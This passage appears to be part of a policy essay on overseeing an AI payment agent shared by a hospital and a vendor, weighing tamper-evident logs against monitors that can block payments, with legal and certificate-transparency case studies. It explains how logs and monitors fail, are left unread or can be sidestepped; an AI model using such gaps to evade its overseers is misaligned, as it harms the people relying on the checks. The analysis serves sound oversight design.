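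In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. He also found that Fujitsu's staff could remotely insert, change or delete transactions in a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. The Post Office had denied for years that this was possible. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more by statute in 2024.

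If each branch had signed its transactions with a key that Fujitsu did not have, an inserted transaction would have lacked a valid signature, which could have exposed the remote changes. Signatures would not have exposed the bugs, because a faulty terminal can sign a wrong total. To expose the bugs, the sub-postmasters needed the detailed data, the fault records, and an independent expert who could test the system.

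The hospital is in the Post Office's position if it can deduct money from the vendor's fee based on the log. A fair contract would therefore give the vendor its own copy of the log, a list of the monitor's known faults, and the right to contest an entry before the hospital deducts anything.

### A safety record in a manager's hands

An accurate record can also harm the people it covers when someone puts it to a new use. *Labor Under Many Eyes*, an essay Karen Levy based on her book about American truckers, describes how this happened with electronic logging devices. Carriers often bought the devices as part of a "fleet management system" that also reports a driver's speed, fuel use and route in real time. Some systems include cameras that monitor the driver's eyelids for signs of tiredness.

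Levy calls this "surveillance interoperability", meaning that the government, employers and other companies have different goals but can build on the same equipment. Regulators acknowledged that many carriers would buy the fuller systems, and based part of their cost-benefit calculation on that. Large carriers supported the requirement partly because it gave them an advantage over small ones, which could less easily afford the devices and had less use for the data. Insurers and companies that sell services to truckers also wanted the data.

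Ari Waldman's 2023 review of the book in Jotwell, an online law journal, retells one exchange from it. Starting at 12:57 one afternoon, a driver's managers messaged the driver for 90 minutes, sometimes a minute apart, asking why the truck was not moving. The driver was asleep. The log existed to show when a driver had to stop, but the managers used it to argue for more driving, pointing out in one message that the driver still had hours left under the legal limit. When the driver replied that there was a bad storm, the managers answered with a forecast of light rain.

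Levy's field research over several years shows that such pressure occurs but does not measure how common it is. She cites an industry survey in which 78 per cent of drivers felt more pressure than before to drive when they thought it better to stop, but acknowledges that the sample was not representative.

One remedy she discusses is to separate the technologies, so that a device that records hours for the regulator does not also feed the employer's system. US regulators considered such a limit for trucks but did not adopt it. Another remedy is to collect less data and delete it sooner, as the EU does with the data that officers receive by radio from passing trucks.

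The hospital's log could be used in similar ways. The hospital's buyers might see that the vendor's staff review only a dozen invoices a day and demand a lower fee. The vendor's managers might rank their clerks by how fast they approve payments. The contract could forbid both, much as aviation law limits the use of cockpit recordings to punish pilots. But keeping the figures from the buyers would be safer, because a buyer who has seen them can ask for a discount without mentioning them, which would make a breach hard to prove.

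### One key per event

Selective disclosure lets a reader open some entries in a log while the rest stay encrypted. In the Agent Flight Recorder, the tamper-evident log contains only fingerprints and basic details, and the recorder encrypts the full content of each event and stores it separately. Every event has its own key, which the recorder calculates in two steps:

batch key = HKDF(master secret, batch number)

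event key = HKDF(batch key, event number)

HKDF is a standard method of deriving one key from another, and nobody can in practice reverse it. If the hospital disputes three payments out of a thousand, the vendor hands over three event keys. The hospital decrypts those three events and compares each with its fingerprint in the log, so the vendor cannot substitute a different invoice. The three keys do not help the hospital work out the keys to the other events.

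The hospital can still see some details without any key, including the time of each event and the name of the tool the agent used. It would know that the agent made a payment at 09:31, but not to whom. It could also estimate how many payments the vendor's agent handles in a day, which might be enough for the buyers.

The protection fails if somebody forces the vendor to reveal a batch key, for instance by subpoena. Whoever has that key can calculate the key of every event in the batch, so an order about one payment could expose 100 events. The master secret would open the entire log. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme protects the other events only in a cooperative audit. They suggest that later versions use zero-knowledge proofs, which could show that a payment followed a rule without revealing the payment.

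The same two-step calculation complicates erasure. If a vendor has to erase a patient's name from a logged invoice, destroying the key for that event is not enough, because the batch key can produce it again. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore say that the vendor must destroy or re-encrypt the batch key material. By their formula, the master secret can also recreate the batch key, so the vendor would have to deal with the master secret too. They do not claim that destroying keys satisfies European data protection law. Whether it does may depend on the country and on what the remaining details reveal.

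A separate random key for each event would be simpler to erase. At 40,000 events a month, the keys would take about 1.3 megabytes, and no single key would open a whole batch. A court could still demand the full list of keys, because encryption does not protect a log from anyone who can compel the keyholder. The vendor can make an entry unrecoverable only by deleting both the key and any readable copy, and a court can forbid that too.

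### The order to keep deleted chats

A court did this to OpenAI in 2025. *The New York Times* and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted evidence of what ChatGPT had written for its users. OpenAI normally removed a chat from its systems within 30 days of the user deleting it. The publishers argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall might be especially likely to delete their chats.

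On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it. In practice the order covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts and most business customers who built products on OpenAI's models. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu, or customers whose contracts meant OpenAI kept no data.

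OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its promises to users and went far beyond what the case needed. The people whose chats it had to keep were not parties to the lawsuit, and most had probably never asked ChatGPT for a newspaper article. One user tried to intervene, arguing that the order amounted to mass surveillance. The judge denied the request, reasoning that keeping data for a lawsuit is not surveillance. OpenAI said it stored the chats separately and that only a small legal and security team could access them. Those limits reduce the risk of misuse, but a person who deletes a chat about an illness usually wants it erased.

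District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. On 9 October Judge Wang ended OpenAI's duty to preserve newly deleted chats as of 26 September, because the parties had settled the issue and not because a court had found the order too broad. The publishers kept their access to what OpenAI had already saved, and OpenAI had to keep preserving chats from certain accounts the publishers had identified.

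A second dispute concerned chats that users had not deleted. In November 2025 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to remove identifying details from 20 million chats and give them to the publishers. Judge Stein upheld that order in January 2026. Removing names and addresses helps protect users, but some can still be recognised from what they write about their work or family.

The publishers were outsiders, neither OpenAI's customers nor its regulator, and similar outsiders could take an interest in the hospital's log. If a supplier sued the vendor over unpaid bills, a court might order the whole log preserved, including entries about other suppliers. Yet preservation orders also protect people who need evidence. One would have helped the woman poisoned by her boiler, but she needed only her own boiler's records from around one night.

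The hospital and the vendor can make a narrow court order practical by storing each payment record so that they can preserve, open or delete it separately. Their contract could say that a dispute suspends deletion only for the records of the disputed payments. A judge could still issue a broader order, but the vendor could propose a workable alternative.

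## When is a log enough, and when must a monitor be able to intervene?

A log helps the hospital only after the agent has acted, however fairly the contract treats both sides. Lawmakers can address a dangerous activity through liability, which makes people pay for the harm they cause, or through regulation, which makes them take precautions beforehand. A log supports liability because it provides evidence afterwards. A monitor that can block or escalate a payment works more like regulation.

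Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compares the two and identifies four factors that decide which is better:

1. whether the authority or the private party knows more about the risk
2. whether the party that causes harm can pay for it in full
3. whether that party may escape being sued
4. how much each system costs to run

Shavell finds that societies choose fairly rationally between liability and direct regulation. They leave ordinary accidents mainly to liability and regulate many activities that endanger health or the environment.

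The comparison with monitors is imperfect because Shavell's ideal regulator wants the lowest total cost for everyone, while the hospital has interests of its own. It might delay a legitimate payment because it is short of cash.

### The four factors applied to a log

The vendor usually knows more about how its agent fails, such as which invoice formats it misreads. A blocking rule fixed in advance makes poor use of that knowledge. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) gives a mathematical version of this argument, in which the regulator cannot see each party's circumstances and must set one standard for all. Low-risk parties then take too much care and high-risk parties too little. Similarly, a rule that holds every payment above $10,000 would delay a routine electricity bill and let through a fraudulent invoice for $9,000. With a log, the vendor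 decides where to check and pays if it decides badly. But the hospital knows more about some things, such as whether it ever ordered the goods, and there is a stronger case for asking it first about those.

The second and third factors weaken liability. In Shavell's model, a party chooses its spending on care, *x*, to minimise

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

where *p(x)* is the chance of an accident, *q* is the chance of being sued for it, *h* is the harm and *y* is the party's assets. The best choice for society minimises *x + p(x) × h*. The two choices differ if the party might not be sued or could not pay in full.

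Suppose the vendor's agent makes about 20 payments a year of $1 million each to suppliers that have just changed their bank account numbers. One such request in 200 comes from a thief, so without any checks there is roughly a 10 per cent chance of losing $1 million in a year. The vendor has only $600,000. Without a log, the hospital has an even chance of proving that the vendor was at fault; a log makes proof certain. The table adds the yearly cost of each type of check to the expected loss.

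| Check on a new account number | Yearly cost | Chance of loss | Total cost to society | Vendor's cost, no log | Vendor's cost with a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 10% | $100,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| Telephone the supplier | $20,000 | 4% | $60,000 | $32,000 | $44,000 |
| Telephone and get written confirmation | $45,000 | 1% | $55,000 | $48,000 | $51,000 |

Without a log, the vendor does best by checking nothing. With one, it phones the supplier but still doesn't pay for the fuller check, which would be best overall. The log makes the vendor more likely to be held liable for the loss but adds nothing to its assets. Shavell (1986) points out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that firms as well as individuals can owe more than their assets and insurance will cover. The hospital could require the vendor to buy insurance or leave a deposit, and an insurer might use the log to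 set the premium.

A log helps most when the offender would otherwise escape. Shavell's examples are harms that are hard to trace or that cost many people a little each. An agent that overpays hundreds of invoices by a few dollars each does this kind of harm, and someone who searches the log can add up the overpayments.

A log is also cheaper to run, since liability is expensive only when something goes wrong, whereas somebody has to enforce a blocking rule every day. A program like Aegis would raise roughly 480 false alarms a month, and at ten minutes each, the vendor's staff would need 80 hours to clear them.

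The hospital can use both. Shavell shows that when liability is imperfect but still deters some harm, combining it with regulation works best, and the required standard can then be lower than if regulation were used alone. For the hospital, this means a narrow power to hold certain payments and a log for the rest. If the vendor had almost no assets, or almost always escaped blame, the hospital would have to rely almost entirely on the power to hold payments.

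### Harm that is permanent or grows too fast

Shavell's model treats harm as a sum of money that somebody can repay, but courts have recognised that some harm can't be repaid. *Safety and Health Regulation* describes a railroad that objected to mining which removed underground pillars, because the ground might sink beneath a train and derail it. The court agreed that paying damages afterwards would not be adequate when lives were at stake. Courts rarely halt an activity in this way, however, and most preventive law consists of administrative rules.

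If an agent emails a patient's file to a stranger, the damage can't be fully undone. The log might identify the file and the recipient, which would let the hospital warn the patient, but nobody can make the stranger forget what he read.

For harm that people can still repair, the hospital needs to learn of it in time. A log is enough only if

detection delay + time to respond < time until the harm is beyond repair

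A faulty agent can make mistakes much faster than a person who pays bills by hand. It could repeat a month's 212 payments in a few minutes, and a clerk who reads the log on Fridays would find out days later. Even AI companies can be too slow. OpenAI did not link its agents to the Hugging Face attack until a week after the attack had ended.

A spending limit can cap the loss that builds up between readings of the log. If the agent may pay out at most $80,000 a day and the clerk reads the log every week, the agent can misdirect at most $560,000 before the next reading, which is just within the $600,000 the vendor can repay. With monthly readings, the possible loss rises to $2.4 million. A limit does let the monitor block payments, but it is much less intrusive than letting the monitor judge each one, and the vendor can plan around it. The hospital can also raise the limit without losing protection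 by reading the log more often.

### The agent, its operator or its developer

A log deters only somebody who can lose something, and an AI agent has no money to pay a fine and no career to protect. In Shavell's model, a party with no assets takes no care, even if it is certain to be sued. The vendor can shut the agent down, retrain it or take away its access to the bank, but these measures work by preventing later actions, not by deterring the agent. Some agents do behave better after a notice about recording, perhaps because it reminds them of a norm, but the hospital should not rely on this as it would on fear of a penalty.

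The operator, here the vendor, does have something to lose. It writes the agent's instructions, chooses the model, decides what the agent may touch and employs the people who check its work. If the contract makes the vendor pay for the agent's mistakes, the log deters carelessness in those choices, but it does not deter the agent at the moment it makes a bad payment. The vendor may also decide that an occasional mistake costs less than preventing it, which is acceptable if the vendor can pay for the mistake.

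The developer, the company that trained the model, may be the only party able to correct the underlying fault, but one customer's log is poor evidence against the developer. If a model misreads one invoice in 1,000, the hospital would see about one such error every five months and could easily put it down to chance, while 500 similar customers would together see about 106 a month. The hospital's log could therefore help deter careless training if customers pooled their records and the records included the model version and the full instructions. Without those details, the developer can blame the vendor's instructions and the vendor can blame the model.

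The hospital can stay out of disputes between the vendor and the developer over who is at fault by making the vendor liable for any mistake, whatever its origin, and leaving the vendor to recover what it can from the developer. The vendor then has a reason to choose a better model and keep good evidence. This is harsh on a small vendor if the developer's terms limit how much the developer will pay, and the hospital again faces the problem of a vendor that cannot pay.

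### A public log of website certificates

Certificate Transparency is a large working example of a log that cannot itself stop anything. When somebody opens a bank's website, the browser checks a certificate, a signed statement that the site's encryption key belongs to the bank. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates, and a browser accepts them from any authority on its list, so one careless authority can help an impostor pose as almost any site.

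The danger became obvious in 2011, when somebody hacked the Dutch authority DigiNotar and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) explains how Certificate Transparency responds to it:

1. Several independent organisations run public logs of certificates.
2. An authority submits each certificate to the logs, which return signed timestamps as proof.
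3. Many browsers reject a certificate unless it comes with proof of entry in at least two logs.
4. Website owners search the logs for certificates that name their sites, and complain about any they did not authorise.

A log timestamps a certificate without any check on whether it is proper. Leaving that check to the site's owner fits Shavell's first factor, because the owner knows which certificates it ordered and the log's keeper does not. Browsers demand proof of logging, so the system is fail-closed for certificates that nobody has logged. Log keepers could have been given a veto, like a hospital that withholds receipts, but a certificate authority refused by one log can use another.

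### How Symantec lost the browsers' trust

On 14 September 2015 Thawte, a certificate authority owned by the security company Symantec, issued a pre-certificate, a preliminary version of a certificate, for google.com. Google had not asked for it. Four days later, Somogyi and Eijdenberg (2015) announced in *Improved Digital Certificate Security* that Google had found it in the logs. Google's Chrome browser had required logging for this type of certificate only since January of that year.

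Symantec then disclosed that it had issued 23 test certificates without the knowledge of the site owners, who included Google and the browser maker Opera. According to Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2015), the logs contained several other questionable certificates that Symantec's report had missed. The second principal could therefore check Symantec's account of its own mistakes without asking for more documents, which METR could not do at OpenAI.

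In January 2017 a public post on a security forum drew attention to another series of questionable Symantec certificates (Silicon Republic, *Google finalises plans to distrust Symantec certificates*). An investigation then found that Symantec had let several other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight. Google claimed that Symantec had known about its security problems for some time and done little (Tom's Hardware, *Google Details Plan To Distrust Symantec Certificates*). A log of certificates could not have contained that information, so the investigators needed other evidence.

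At the end of July 2017, after long public debate, the Chrome team and others in the field agreed on a plan to phase out trust in Symantec's certificates. Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) sets out the plan. Chromium, the project behind Chrome, describes the decision in *Symantec Legacy PKI* as a consensus across browsers. Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, which also ran one of the logs that had recorded the google.com pre-certificate.

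The penalty worked because an authority's certificates are worth little if browsers reject them, and the browser makers did not have to sue anyone. But they took almost two years from the first discovery to agree on a plan. The penalty also burdened innocent websites, much as revoking a logging device burdens honest truck carriers. Google's *Distrust of the Symantec PKI* (2018) warned site operators that their sites would break in major browsers unless they replaced the certificates. The case is good evidence that a log can lead to a severe sanction, but weaker evidence of deterrence, because nobody knows how many improper certificates other authorities would have issued without the logs.

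### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs a free service at 1.1.1.1 that looks up the numerical addresses of websites. Anyone impersonating the service could see which sites people visit or send them to fake ones. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. Fina said it had issued them for internal testing and entered the wrong addresses.

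All 12 certificates were in the public logs, but Cloudflare did not notice any of them for more than 18 months. Fina revoked five within an hour of issuing them, and the other seven lasted between 9 and 102 days. On 1 September 2025 somebody raised the matter on the discussion site Hacker News. Cloudflare then misjudged two direct reports before its team noticed a message on a public mailing list on 3 September. On the same day, Zhang (2025) publicly listed the certificates in *Incident Report* and noted that three were still valid.

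Almost all of the delay came from nobody reading the log. Once the right people at Cloudflare picked up the message, they notified Fina and Microsoft within 77 minutes, and Fina had revoked the remaining certificates within 20 hours.

Cloudflare was unusually well equipped to read the log, since it runs certificate logs itself and has a service that alerts customers to suspicious certificates. It identifies three failures. First, its system did not send alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses. Second, it did not filter alerts well enough, and it had too many names and certificates for staff to review by hand. Third, because the alerts were so noisy, it had not turned them on for all its own domains.

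The discovery also depended on luck, because Fina could have left the certificates out of the logs. Browsers require proof of logging, but most programs that use a service like 1.1.1.1 do not, so they would still have accepted the certificates if they trusted Fina. Chrome, Mozilla, Apple and Android did not trust Fina by default, but Microsoft did. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates, but it could not be certain because it cannot see someone intercepting traffic between a user and its service.

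Google found its pre-certificate within four days, while Cloudflare took a year and a half, although both could search public logs and the logs worked in both cases. Logging did not stop Fina from issuing the certificates, perhaps because its staff thought they were harmless tests or did not expect anyone to look.

### The case for settling for a log

When two principals cannot agree on whether a monitor may block actions, their only realistic choices are often a log or no monitor. A log costs little, delays no payments, and remains useful even if nobody reads it at first. Fifteen minutes after declaring an incident, Cloudflare had a list of nine of the 12 certificates, and it could then check every other name it owned. Without a log, it would have had to reconstruct a year and a half of events from whatever the offender chose to disclose.

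A log can also help the parties agree later on whether to let the monitor block payments. After a year, the hospital's log would contain about 2,500 payments. The two sides could run a proposed blocking rule on them and count how many bad payments it would have stopped and how many honest ones it would have delayed. They could then check the vendor's objection about false alarms against those counts, and the hospital might find that the rule it prefers would have stopped no bad payments.

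### The case that a log misleads

The opposing argument is that a log can leave the second principal worse off than it would be without one. Suppose a hospital clerk compares invoices with the bank statement each month and catches 80 per cent of double payments. The hospital gets a log, decides it no longer needs the clerk's check, and reads a random 5 per cent of the entries instead, so it now catches only about 5 per cent of double payments.

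The log also gives the vendor a new defence. If the hospital could have seen the double payment in March but did not complain until November, the vendor can argue that the hospital accepted the payment or should share the loss. A vendor that wants to avoid stronger oversight can also cite the log as proof that oversight already exists, and the hospital may then never get more than the log it accepted as a minimum.

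Cloudflare's experience supports part of this argument, because a capable company with a strong interest in reading a log still failed to do so, but it does not show that Cloudflare dropped any other check because the log existed. The objection applies mainly to logs that nobody reads. The hospital can guard against that by keeping its old checks until the log has proved better, naming the person who must read the log, and occasionally slipping a false double payment into that person's copy to see whether anyone notices. The contract should say that access to the log does not count as accepting its contents, and should set a date to reconsider stronger powers. A log is a worthwhile minimum if these terms are in place; otherwise, the hospital might do better to spend the money on its clerk.

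### Two payments

The factors lead to different answers for two payments the hospital's agent might make. One is a second payment of Birch Linen's $4,800 laundry bill. The other is $1 million for a scanner, sent to an account number that the supplier has apparently just changed.

| Factor | Second payment to Birch Linen | $1 million to a new account |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk? | The vendor, which has both payments on file | The supplier, whom the hospital can telephone |
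| Can the vendor pay for the harm? | Yes | Only $600,000 of it |
| Can the vendor escape blame? | Hardly, given the log and the bank statement | Less easily with a log, but the thief probably can |
| How many payments would a hold affect? | Around 200 a month | About 20 a year |
| Can anyone undo the harm? | Yes, by a refund or a credit on the next bill | Rarely, once the thief has moved the money |
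| How soon must somebody notice? | Within weeks | Possibly within hours |

For Birch Linen, a log is enough. If holding and checking a payment costs $15 in staff time, and one payment in 500 is a duplicate, holding every payment of this size would save an average of at most $9.60 per payment, even if Birch refunded nothing.

For the scanner, the hospital should have the power to hold the payment. The fuller check costs $2,250 each time and prevents nine in ten of these thefts, so it avoids an expected loss of $4,500. The vendor would not choose that check for itself, because it cannot lose more than $600,000. The power should cover the first payment to any new account number, however the agent labels the transaction, and should end once the supplier has confirmed the number in writing. If nobody answers, the money should stay where it is, because the supplier can wait another day for its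 million dollars and the hospital probably could not get it back from a thief.
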